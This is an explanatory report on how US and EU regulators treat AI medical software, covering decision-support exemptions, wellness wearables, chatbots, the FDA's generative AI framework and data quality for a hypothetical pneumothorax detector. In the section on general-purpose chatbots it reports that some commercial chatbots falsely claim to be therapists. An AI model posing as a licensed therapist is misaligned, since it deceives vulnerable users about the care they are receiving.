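3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
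4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January.

The first criterion is the easiest to check, and the pneumothorax software fails it. The boundary is less clear for repeated measurements. The FDA counts a single laboratory blood glucose result as medical information and readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, but it acknowledges a continuum between the two.

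Under the third criterion, software may offer a clinician a list of options, even a ranked one. In the FDA's view, software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment fails this criterion and is still a device. But the agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples show how small a change can end this leniency:

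| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
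| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

The FDA's commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, presented the January revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that the FDA kept many of its existing policies and that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. That is right for software that analyzes images or is used in emergencies. The change matters more for software that works from written records, because a tool that reads a patient's symptoms and test results and suggests a single diagnosis may now reach hospitals without FDA review. The condition that the alternatives be improbable is also partly circular, since the software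 often makes that judgment itself.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. The FDA recommends that the company state the intended use, users and patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm. The software should also show the clinician when patient information is missing. A device application would contain much of the same information, but here no reviewer has to read it before the product goes on sale.

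The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet this criterion, because people tend to rely too much on a computer's suggestion (automation bias), especially when they have no time to consider anything else. But a busy doctor on an ordinary ward may also skip the review. Under the statute, the criterion depends on what the maker intends the doctor to do, and the FDA says only that developers may need usability tests "in some cases". As a last resort, the US health secretary can end the exemption for a particular software function after a comment period, if they find that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

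The exemption applies only to advice for professionals. Software that gives the same recommendation to a patient or a family carer is a device.

### Wellness products

Section 520(o)(1)(B) of the same Act excludes software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, as long as it is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA's policy in *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, is more lenient, as the agency does not intend to examine whether a low-risk product is a device if its maker intends it only for general wellness. A product is not low-risk if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could injure people without specific controls.

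The wording of a company's claims about its software matters a lot, even if the code is the same. A company may say that software which tracks sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety" as part of a healthy lifestyle, but it may not say that the software helps treat an anxiety disorder.

The 2026 version also covers wearable sensors that estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart rate variability. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) attributes this change to a shift in the agency's view of what is low-risk. The sensor must be non-invasive, and the company must not offer it as a substitute for an authorised device or use its output to guide medical treatment. The product may notify users that seeing a professional could be helpful, but the notification must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal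 or include a clinical threshold.

These conditions are unusually easy to check because a reviewer can read every message the product can display. The FDA considers a product's interface and functions as well as its advertising, so a disclaimer on the box doesn't protect a product whose app gives treatment guidance.

The policy is weaker on the accuracy of readings. It allows values that resemble clinical ones if they have been validated, and the manufacturer's own testing can be enough. If a watch shows a systolic blood pressure of 118 when the true value is 165, its owner may decide not to see a doctor, even though the company never claimed that the watch could detect high blood pressure. The policy bars the company from naming diseases, but owners can still draw their own conclusions from the readings. The FDA warns that inclusion under the policy doesn't establish that a product is safe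 or effective.

Products in this category already use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. According to MedTech Dive, a trade publication, the diabetes company Dexcom added a generative feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024. The feature analyses users' data and gives personalised wellness recommendations. Dexcom said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA before release.

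### General-purpose chatbots

Makers of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude commonly tell users not to treat the answers as professional medical advice, but many people ask medical questions anyway. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users said they had used one for their mental health. He added that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. According to MedTech Dive, which reported his remarks, commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's purview.

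The legal basis for this is less secure than it sounds. If a chatbot tells a patient how much insulin to take, its output closely resembles a medical device's. But the maker doesn't sell the chatbot for this purpose, and a search engine or medical textbook can also supply an answer. However, a maker that trains its model on medical questions and publishes the model's scores on medical tests has given regulators some evidence of how it expects people to use the model. That evidence is stronger if the maker also advertises the scores.

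In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, but it did not explain which features make a function a device (Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)). The law firm Hall Render advises companies to consider realistic outputs and user interactions as well as their own claims (Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026)).

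Many companies are staying close to the boundary of FDA regulation while they wait. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools now on sale are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". These tools do administrative work, for instance, or follow up on established guidelines.

### The same products under EU law

The EU is stricter than the US about decision support. Its Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. In the 2017 Snitem case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a software function that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses is a medical device. The FDA lists drug-interaction alerts for clinicians among its examples of software that is not a device. A company could therefore sell the same hospital program in the US without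 applying to the FDA, but would usually need a notified body to assess it in the EU.

For wellness products and chatbots, EU law depends on the maker's intention much as US law does. Recital 19 of the regulation excludes general-purpose software, "even when used in a healthcare setting", and software for lifestyle and well-being purposes. The Court of Justice ruled similarly on hardware in the 2012 Brain Products case, holding that equipment for recording brain activity was not a medical device unless its manufacturer intended it for a medical purpose.

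The AI Act's broader concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of such misuse, take measures against them and describe them in the instructions. The Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to assess foreseeable misuse in their risk management, so the pneumothorax company must do so before the AI Act's duties apply in August 2028.

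For the pneumothorax software, foreseeable misuse would include an emergency doctor who treats a flag as a diagnosis, a radiologist who skims images that the software hasn't flagged, and a hospital that runs the software on children. The company could block use on children by having the software reject images of patients under 18. It could make misuse by emergency doctors less likely by showing flags only to radiologists. A warning in the instructions would be a weaker measure, since the people who misuse the product may not have read them. A reviewer can check whether the file lists each misuse and a measure against it, but the Act doesn't specify how likely a misuse must be before it counts as reasonably foreseeable.

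These duties have little effect on chatbots, because they apply only to high-risk systems. A chatbot whose maker gives it no medical purpose is not a medical device, so it is not classed as high-risk on that ground. The AI Act's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models cover documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, systemic risks, but none sets an accuracy standard for medical answers.

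Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. A company that sold another firm's general chatbot as a tool for diagnosing chest pain could not pass those duties back to that firm.

### The FDA's two-axis framework

In its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, the FDA considers judging a generative AI function by what it does as well as by what its maker calls it. The paper applies only to functions that already meet the definition of a device. It has no regulatory force, and the FDA states on its web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose or implement any change of policy. The FDA does not address whether it has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses.

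Risk rises along two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, which has four levels: providing information that doesn't direct anyone to act, providing information that directs someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The second is how serious the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA applications, describes examples from the FDA paper. A cardiovascular risk score is non-directive information, while a pointed message to seek emergency care directs action. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low on the scale of consequences. Advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin, ranks high, even though the software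 only provides information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection carries less risk than ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA treats directiveness as a continuum. Hall Render explains that output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". A patient who reads "people with your readings usually take two more units tonight" has in effect received an instruction.

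Adding "talk to your doctor" would not necessarily change this. Innolitics reports that the FDA firmly holds that the disclaimer does not make action-directing output less directive. Hall Render says it "may not" do so, and Crowell & Moring say the agency is still considering the matter. The more cautious readings fit the paper's status better, but the reasoning behind the firm reading is sound, because the patient must decide about tonight's dose before the doctor's office opens.

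The FDA also raises the possibility that a conversation's purpose will change as it goes on. For example, the maker of the pneumothorax software, which is not generative, might add a chat window where doctors can ask about flagged images. Its answers might begin by explaining what a flag means and later advise on inserting a drain. According to Innolitics, the FDA would assess such a product on complete, realistic conversations. It may also rate patient-facing functions as riskier because patients often can't tell whether an answer is wrong. A tool that sends everyone to the emergency department would not count as safe, since unnecessary visits also cause harm.

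*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the risk management standard. The comparison works only in part. Less supervision makes an error more likely to reach the patient, but neither axis covers how often the software makes errors. An autonomous tool that is almost never wrong could do less harm than an advisory one that is often wrong. The FDA would have to determine the error rate from testing.

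The framework also sets no requirements for companies yet. Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how positions on the grid correspond to its three device classes, or how much evidence each position would require. The FDA's earlier discussion paper on AI, published in 2019, led to an action plan in 2021 and to major guidance only years later. For now, a company can use the two axes to check whether its intended-use statement makes clear how independently the software acts and what could happen if the output is wrong.

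### Has the FDA cleared a device built on a language model?

Whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device depends on what counts as one. On 25 June 2026, UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared what the company called the first medical device software with patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods. Later that year, a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI-enabled device.

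UpDoc's product, which helps people with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, has an FDA clearance that Innolitics dates to 23 December 2025. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a mobile app for patients, a web portal for clinicians and a "Conversation Service", but never mentions a language model. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database classifies the product as a drug-dose calculator.

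The two statements are compatible if the language model only conducts the conversation. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* supports this reading with a company patent in which a language model handles the dialogue but a separate clinical algorithm determines the dose. On this evidence, the FDA has cleared a device that contains a language model, but not one in which the model makes the medical decision.

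UpDoc's intended use is narrow. According to the FDA, it is available only on prescription, for adults with type 2 diabetes, and patients with type 1 diabetes should not use it. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rules for adjusting them and the target glucose levels, and the software computes each instruction from that plan. A predetermined change control plan allows UpDoc to add languages and new ways to enter data, but the dosing logic must stay "deterministic", so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. The FDA's clearance letter states that a major change in intended use would need a new application.

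This design avoids much, but not all, of the difficulty of testing open-ended advice. If a patient says "eighteen" and the software records "eighty", even a reliable formula will calculate from the wrong number. The FDA's summary lists no clinical study. It describes usability studies and software testing as satisfactory but gives no rate for such errors.

Other generative products are reaching patients or moving towards the market by different routes. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has given "breakthrough" status to tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft radiology reports, although this status does not authorise their sale. An FDA pilot called TEMPO exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

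### What industry, clinicians and patients want

The FDA accepted comments on its discussion paper until 19 October 2026. It received more than 500, with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies. Members of all these groups have also taken competing positions in earlier FDA consultations and in interviews about the paper.

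Industry groups have generally opposed new requirements. After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were enough to regulate generative AI (Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). The best argument for this position is that device rules already depend on purpose and risk. If two products calculate the same insulin dose, it is hard to justify stricter rules for one just because it contains a language model.

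Some companies, however, welcome new guidance. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, praised the discussion paper and told MedTech Dive that without FDA leadership, companies would face a patchwork of rules, or bad actors followed by reactionary regulation. Elad Walach, who heads the imaging company Aidoc, called specific guidance helpful but not critical.

In the same 2024 round, the American College of Radiology said that the FDA needed to update its pathways for generative AI, as Al-Faruque reported. In a separate consultation on monitoring AI devices, medical groups argued that manufacturers should be responsible for reporting problems (MedTech Dive). Their case rests on manufacturers having information that clinicians lack. A radiologist may notice that one draft report is wrong, but only the manufacturer can see that the same error has appeared in 50 hospitals since the last update.

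Patients' representatives have called for the broadest oversight. At the November 2024 meeting, a patient speaker named Cordovano said that patients were at "a complete disadvantage" because they don't know where AI is being used in their care (MedTech Dive). Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not their makers market them for health (MedTech Dive). His proposal addresses the underlying problem, since a person who follows bad advice about insulin suffers the same harm regardless of the terms of service.

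Taken literally, though, it would be hard to carry out under device law. A general chatbot can discuss every disease with every kind of patient, so its maker could never test it for all of them. Regulators could instead focus on a few kinds of output that can quickly cause serious harm, such as doses of dangerous drugs or advice on whether to seek emergency care. These are already high-risk under the two-axis framework. To apply that framework to general chatbots, the FDA would first have to decide that such an output can make a software function a device even when the maker disclaims any medical purpose.

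## Collecting, cleaning and describing the data

A reviewer can judge a model only on examples it wasn't trained on, and needs to know where the training and test data came from, what the company did to them, and whether the patients resemble those in the intended-use statement. The pneumothorax company will get most of its X-rays from hospital archives, which exist for patient care rather than for training software.

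The FDA covers this work in the data management chapter of its 2025 draft, and IMDRF in its draft N93. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will bind makers of high-risk devices from August 2028. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents STANDING Together, 29 recommendations on documenting and using health data, drawn up with input from more than 350 people in 58 countries. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (Schwabe, Becker and colleagues, 2024) reviews 120 publications and divides data quality into 15 dimensions, such as completeness and variety. ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of voluntary standards on data quality for machine learning in any industry.

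### Describing the data, justifying them or meeting a threshold

A document can require a company to describe its data (for example, to state what share of the patients are women), to justify the data (to argue that this share is high enough), or to meet a threshold (such as at least 40% women). A reviewer can check a threshold with little room for dispute, but a company can fully meet a requirement to describe its data even if the data are poor.

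The table shows the most demanding request that four of the documents make at each step. Nearly all are requests to describe or justify.

| Step | 2025 US draft | N93 (draft) | EU AI Act, Article 10 | STANDING Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Justify | Justify | Assess suitability | Justify |
| Inclusion and exclusion | Justify for test data | Define before collection or analysis | Not named | Justify |
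| Provenance | Describe | Describe | Describe | Describe |
| Cleaning | Test data: only as the device would | Maker sets its own "stop thresholds" | Free of errors as far as possible | Justify |
| Missing values | Justify for test data | Describe, as part of cleaning | Complete as far as possible | Describe, with causes |
| Synthetic data | Justify | Justify | Not named | Justify |
| Patients, equipment, sites | Justify; three US sites "may be appropriate" | Justify; disclose gaps | "Sufficiently representative" | Justify; disclose gaps |

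METRIC and ISO/IEC 5259 are missing from the table because they mainly offer ways to examine data. Schwabe and colleagues call METRIC's categories "awareness dimensions" and did not supply measures for them. A follow-up, *Metric Hub* (2026), adds a library of measures, a card explaining each one, and decision trees for choosing among them. Part 2 of ISO/IEC 5259 also defines measures but leaves the target values to the user. The company can calculate that 94% of its records state the patient's sex, but it must decide for itself whether that is enough.

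"Fit for purpose" is a key phrase in these documents. IMDRF applies it to all data, and the FDA applies it to synthetic data and data from routine care. For routine care data, the FDA partly defines the phrase by asking companies to assess both relevance and reliability.

The other is "sufficiently representative", from Article 10(3) of the AI Act. The same paragraph requires data to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", and recital 67, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends this wording to the labels. A non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page leaves out these qualifications and says that data sets must be "representative, and free of errors", which no hospital archive could satisfy. The binding text is more realistic, but it gives no figure, so the company has to argue that its data are good enough.

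### Choosing the sources

The company can use data from hospital archives, public X-ray collections or its own new study. The FDA asks for the name of each site, the period of collection and, for an existing database, why it is appropriate. Alderman and colleagues also ask what patients were told about the use of their data. Article 10 requires a company's data governance to cover where the data came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected.

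The reason data were first collected affects which patients they include. A clinical trial leaves out everyone who failed its entry criteria, as Alderman and colleagues point out. Routine records can reflect costs and patients' preferences as well as medical need, according to IMDRF. Data can also be out of date. For example, Schwabe and colleagues note that 20-year-old cholesterol measurements are no basis for predicting a patient's heart disease risk today. An old collection of X-rays may come from detectors that few hospitals still use.

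If data sources are combined badly, the model can learn to rely on a feature that accompanies the disease in the data instead of on signs of the disease itself. The FDA describes image collections in which every diseased case came from the same instrument, or in which photographs of melanoma included a ruler. Suppose the pneumothorax company took its images of collapsed lungs from a trauma centre with portable X-ray units and its normal images from a clinic with fixed ones. The model could learn to recognise the portable unit, and it would still score well on test data with the same pattern. The company could detect this by calculating its results separately for each type of unit.

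Chest drains pose a similar risk. Doctors insert them to treat pneumothorax, so archive images of the condition often show one, and a model may learn to detect the tube instead. The intended-use statement excludes patients with drains. If the company also excludes these patients from the test data, a model that relies on the tube will perform poorly on the test, which will expose the problem.

US and EU regulators both consider where data come from. The FDA says AI devices may need a higher proportion of US data in clinical validation than other devices do, but doesn't specify the proportion. A company that uses foreign data should explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States. Article 10(4) of the EU AI Act requires data sets to take account of the geographical setting in which the system will be used, so a US-only data set that satisfies the FDA may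 not meet the EU requirement. IMDRF suggests collecting data from several sources early on, partly to avoid later "bridging" studies that connect the evidence to a new population.

### Setting the criteria in advance

IMDRF says it is critical to define inclusion and exclusion criteria before collecting data or, if the data already exist, before analysing them. A reviewer can check this by comparing the date of the protocol with the date the company extracted the images. In its data chapter, the FDA asks for the criteria but not for the date they were defined.

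The date when the exclusion criteria were set matters because a company that has already seen its results can choose criteria that improve them. For instance, it might notice that the software does badly on images of patients who were lying down, and then exclude those images as "non-standard views".

The pneumothorax company can take most of its criteria from the intended-use statement: frontal X-rays of patients aged 18 or over, from an emergency department, with no chest drain and no known pneumothorax. Any further exclusion needs a reason. Alderman and colleagues also ask which groups the collection process left out unintentionally. Sampling only large urban hospitals, for example, can exclude people who live in remote areas.

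### Recording where the data came from

IMDRF distinguishes the provenance of data, which covers the inputs, systems and processes that created it, from its lineage, which covers its origin, movement and changes over time. The provenance of an X-ray might be that a portable unit at hospital B took it on 4 March 2025. Its lineage would show that the hospital removed the patient's name, and that the company reduced the image size and included the smaller image in the third version of the training set.

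These records are most useful when something goes wrong. For example, if the company discovers that hospital B's export software reduced the contrast of every image for a month, a complete record lets it find the affected images and every model it trained on them. The FDA therefore asks for version control and consistent site identifiers, and METRIC lists traceability as a subdimension.

One public collection may contain another, so the company could have two copies of the same X-ray under different names. This would also make it harder to keep the test data separate. IMDRF advises manufacturers to prevent such duplication when they combine sources.

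Provenance is often incomplete when a company builds on someone else's model. The FDA asks which data set the supplier used for the original training, but the supplier may refuse to say. IMDRF tells manufacturers to consider how such gaps could affect safety, and notes that general-purpose models are typically not trained on data that represent the intended patients. Alderman and colleagues ask data users to state which documentation they can't provide and explain why. None of them treats a gap in provenance as a sufficient reason to reject the data.

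### Cleaning the data

IMDRF follows ISO/IEC 5259-4 in defining data cleaning as correcting or deleting records that are incomplete, incorrect or irrelevant. The FDA accepts such cleaning for training data if the company describes it, but recommends processing test data only in ways that reflect the data the model will receive in use. The company should justify each processing step by showing that the finished device treats its inputs in the same way.

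Nobody sorts the X-rays in an emergency department before the software receives them. Some will be blurred, often because the patient was too ill to keep still or hold their breath. If the company removes these images from the test, it measures performance on an easier group of patients than the software will be used on.

Suppose the test data contain 200 X-rays with a pneumothorax, 160 sharp and 40 blurred. The software flags 152 of the sharp images (95%) and would flag 24 of the blurred ones (60%).

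| | Blurred images stay in the test | Staff remove them before the test | The device itself rejects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images scored | 200 | 160 | 160 |
| Correct flags in the test | 176 | 152 | 152 |
| Sensitivity on scored images | 88% | 95% | 95% |
| Correct flags in real use, per 200 patients with a pneumothorax | 176 | 176 | 152 |

Removing the blurred images by hand raises the reported sensitivity from 88% to 95% without improving the software.

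If the device has a built-in quality check that labels blurred images "not analysed", the company can reasonably report 95% sensitivity for the images the device analyses, but it must also report how many the device rejects. In this example, the device with the quality check flags only 76% of all patients with a pneumothorax, fewer than the device that analyses every image, so the 95% figure alone would make the less helpful product look better. The FDA asks companies to describe any quality checks on inputs and how these fit the intended patients and setting.

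Cleaning training data can also do harm. Schwabe and colleagues warn that a model may perform poorly in the clinic if its training data were much less noisy than clinical data, and that adding noise sometimes helps. IMDRF wants cleaned data to represent what the model will encounter, and it doesn't limit this to test data. For the pneumothorax software, this is better advice than the FDA's more permissive approach to training data. The company should delete a knee X-ray misfiled as a chest X-ray, but keep the blurred chest X-rays. It should also ask what the device would do with a knee X-ray, since IMDRF advises using anomalies found during cleaning to plan risk controls.

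IMDRF also recommends setting "stop thresholds" for cleaning in advance, but doesn't define the term or suggest a figure. The pneumothorax company might decide that if more than 5% of a hospital's images need correction, it will stop correcting them and investigate the hospital's export process. A reviewer could check whether the company followed this rule, but not whether 5% was the right threshold.

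### Missing values

In a collection of X-rays, the missing values are mostly facts about the patient or the image, such as age, ethnicity or the type of X-ray unit. The model may not need these values, but without them the company can't show how the software performs in different groups. IMDRF notes that age and sex can be worth collecting for this reason alone.

Alderman and colleagues make the most detailed request, asking for the proportion of missing data, the causes if known, and any systematic differences between groups. They also ask how often an attribute appears as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say". The FDA accepts that some patient characteristics will be unavailable, but asks the company to explain why and to justify using the data without them.

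The overall percentage of missing data can hide a serious problem. If 10% of records lack the patient's weight because staff don't weigh people who go straight to the resuscitation room, deleting those records would remove many of the sickest patients. Schwabe and colleagues use the term "informative missingness" for gaps that carry information, such as a missing cholesterol value that suggests the doctor saw no need for the test.

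The company could instead fill the gaps with estimates, which is called imputation. This keeps the patients in the data. But when a missing value is one of the model's inputs, the company should impute it in the test data only if the finished device would do the same.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are artificial records, such as X-rays made by an image generator. IMDRF distinguishes them from augmented data, which are altered copies of real images. Rotating an X-ray slightly or changing its brightness gives the model more varied training images without changing the diagnosis. Some alterations are harmful, such as mirroring a chest X-ray, which puts the heart on the wrong side.

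The FDA asks for a comprehensive explanation of how the company generated any synthetic data and why they are fit for purpose. IMDRF makes a similar request and suggests tagging synthetic data as soon as they are created, so that nobody later mistakes them for real patient data. It also warns that some countries may not accept them. Alderman and colleagues caution that adding synthetic patients to fill a gap left by an under-represented group can itself introduce bias.

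Synthetic data are most problematic when they are used to test the software. If the company had 30 X-rays of very small pneumothoraces and generated 300 more from them, the software's score on all 330 would look statistically precise, but the evidence would still come from only 30 patients. IMDRF doubts whether synthetic data can adequately replace human data in validation studies, but none of the documents in the table sets a maximum share of synthetic data.

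### Showing that the data represent the intended use

The documents are most detailed on representativeness, or how closely the data match the patients, equipment and settings of the intended use. The FDA asks for the distribution of disease severity and subtypes, age, sex, race, ethnicity, height and weight, as well as the equipment, sites and conditions of data collection. For the pneumothorax software, these details would include the size of the collapse and whether the patient was upright or lying down. The company should also report performance by subgroup.

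Alderman and colleagues recommend naming in advance the groups for whom a model may perform worse, then looking for others in the results. They cite research in which chest X-ray models trained on large public data sets underdiagnosed disease in underserved groups. If a company can't find enough patients from a group, IMDRF suggests telling users and taking measures such as further local validation or more cautious labelling.

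"Representative" can mean that the data contain each group in the same proportion as the population, or that they contain enough of each group to measure performance in it. These aims can conflict. Suppose 6% of emergency chest X-rays are of people over 85, and 2% of those show a pneumothorax. A proportional sample of 1,000 X-rays would include 60 from this group, probably only one of them with a pneumothorax. The company would learn almost nothing about how often the software misses a pneumothorax in people over 85.

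Schwabe and colleagues say it may help to overrepresent rare conditions in the training data. For the test data, the company can collect extra cases from people over 85, report their results separately, and weight them at their true share of 6% in the overall figure.

Article 10(3) allows companies to meet its criteria with a combination of data sets. This helps when one hospital treats few older patients and another treats many. But if a group appears only in the training data, the company has no evidence of how the software performs for that group. A reviewer should therefore check the make-up of the test data separately.

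The FDA gives the clearest number. In a draft, it says that relying on a single site is generally not appropriate and that using "at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites" may be appropriate for clinical validation. This is only an example, and a weak design could satisfy it. University hospitals in Boston, Chicago and Los Angeles would qualify even if they all used the same make of X-ray unit, and so would a study that took 980 patients from one hospital and ten from each of two others. The FDA also encourages a mix of practice settings, such as large academic and community hospitals, but sets no minimum for each.

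Three sites are also a small sample if performance varies between hospitals. Suppose one hospital in five has equipment on which the software fails. If the company picks three hospitals at random, the chance that none has this equipment is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. With ten hospitals, it falls to about 11%. Three sites are a reasonable minimum, but a good result at all three is weak evidence that the software will work everywhere.

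### A data description for the pneumothorax software

The company could describe its test data as follows, with one line on training data. The figures are invented. "Partly" means the document calls for only part of the line or for something related. For METRIC, "yes" means the framework has a matching dimension or subdimension.

| Line in the description | 2025 US draft | N93 (draft) | Article 10 | STANDING Together | METRIC |
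|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The X-rays come from the emergency departments of two academic and two community hospitals in four US states, January to December 2025. None of these hospitals supplied training data. | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| The hospitals took the X-rays for routine care. An ethics board approved their reuse without individual consent. | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
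| The company set its criteria on 12 January 2026, before extracting any images. Of 12,480 adult examinations, it excluded 310 with a chest drain and 170 with a known pneumothorax, leaving 12,000. | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Staff removed no images for poor quality. The device's own check rejected 360 (3%), which the results show as "not analysed". | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
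| Ethnicity is unknown for 18% of patients overall and 31% at hospital C, which does not record it at registration. | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| The test data contain no synthetic images. The training data include rotated and brightened copies of real images, each with a tag. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 240 patients (2%) have a pneumothorax. Women make up 52% of patients, and ages range from 18 to 99. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
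| Portable units produced 35% of the images. The units come from three manufacturers. | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Only 14 patients over 85 have a pneumothorax, so sensitivity in this group is uncertain. The instructions say so. | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| This is version 2.1 of the data set. A log lists every change since the hospitals exported the images. | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |

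ISO/IEC 5259 could supply measures for several lines of the table, such as the share of missing values. No single document calls for everything in the table, although the US draft comes closest. The line on people over 85 may be the most useful to a sceptical reviewer because it shows the limits of the evidence.

Data can be fully described and still be inadequate. If only 2% of the images came from portable units, the company could fill in every line of the description truthfully, and the reviewer would still have to decide whether 2% was enough.

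### Should regulators set thresholds?

Regulators avoid general thresholds mainly because devices differ too much. For example, a minimum number of hospitals makes sense for X-ray software but not for an app people use at home. The FDA wants its draft to apply broadly to AI-enabled devices and says it will decide what testing each one needs based on risk. It refers companies to other guidances for particular technologies. IMDRF also avoids general thresholds because it intends N93 as neither regulation nor guidance.

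The lack of thresholds is also difficult for regulators. In the STANDING Together consultations, regulators and others said it was hard to know what standard to set for acceptable practice. Alderman and colleagues describe a tension between the wish for "specific and clear targets" and the desire of data curators and innovators to limit the burden and keep some flexibility. The final recommendations contain no numerical targets. Each item calls for a reflective statement instead of a yes or no, and openly documented limitations count as a strength.

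That approach suits people who share data for research, who might otherwise hide its flaws. It is less suitable for a company seeking permission to sell a product, because disclosing that the data include few older patients doesn't make the software safer for those patients.

The best answer to the regulators' argument is that devices of the same type differ much less than devices in general. The FDA already writes special controls for individual types, including software that triages X-rays. For that software, it could add a minimum number of sites or require images from both portable and fixed X-ray machines. Companies might then do only the minimum, but a reviewer could still ask for more where the risk justified it.

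Another weakness of thresholds for the make-up of the data is that a group's share of patients does not determine how precise the result for that group is. A large data set with 20% women may give a more precise result for women than a small one with 50%. For most groups, it would be better to limit the statistical uncertainty of the result than to require a fixed share of patients.

The pneumothorax company can set its own minimums without waiting for regulators. Before collecting any data, it can write into the protocol that it needs, for example, 100 cases of pneumothorax from portable units and 50 in people over 85. The reviewer may disagree with the numbers but can still check whether the company met them.

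## Setting the correct answers and keeping the test data separate

To measure how many collapsed lungs its software finds, the pneumothorax company has to know which of its test X-rays show a collapsed lung. It also has to keep all the test X-rays away from the model and the people who build it. A mistake in either step can change the measured sensitivity by tens of percentage points, even if the data are complete and match the intended patients.

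### Choosing a reference standard

The FDA, in its 2025 draft, describes the reference standard as the "best available representative truth" about the patient and wants it to reflect the clinical task. Many AI papers call it the "ground truth". Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, advise against that term because the labels in a medical data set may be uncertain.

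The company has three practical sources for the answer:

- Radiologists can read the test X-rays again. This works for every patient, but a reader can't label a pneumothorax that the X-ray doesn't show.
- A CT scan from about the same time shows much smaller pneumothoraces. However, only some patients have one, and they tend to be more seriously ill or injured than the rest.
- The hospital's original report already exists, and software can extract a label from it. The label then repeats whatever the first radiologist missed.

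Dentistry shows how much this choice can matter. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of software that looks for inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 34 of them, the label came from a person reading the same image as the software, or its origin was unclear. One commercial product had a sensitivity of 92.3% against readers of the same images, but 47.9% against blinded readings of three-dimensional scans. Differences in patients or software version may explain part of that gap, but dental X-rays also miss many lesions. In a study of teeth from cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the lesions that tissue samples confirmed, while a three-dimensional scan revealed 89%.

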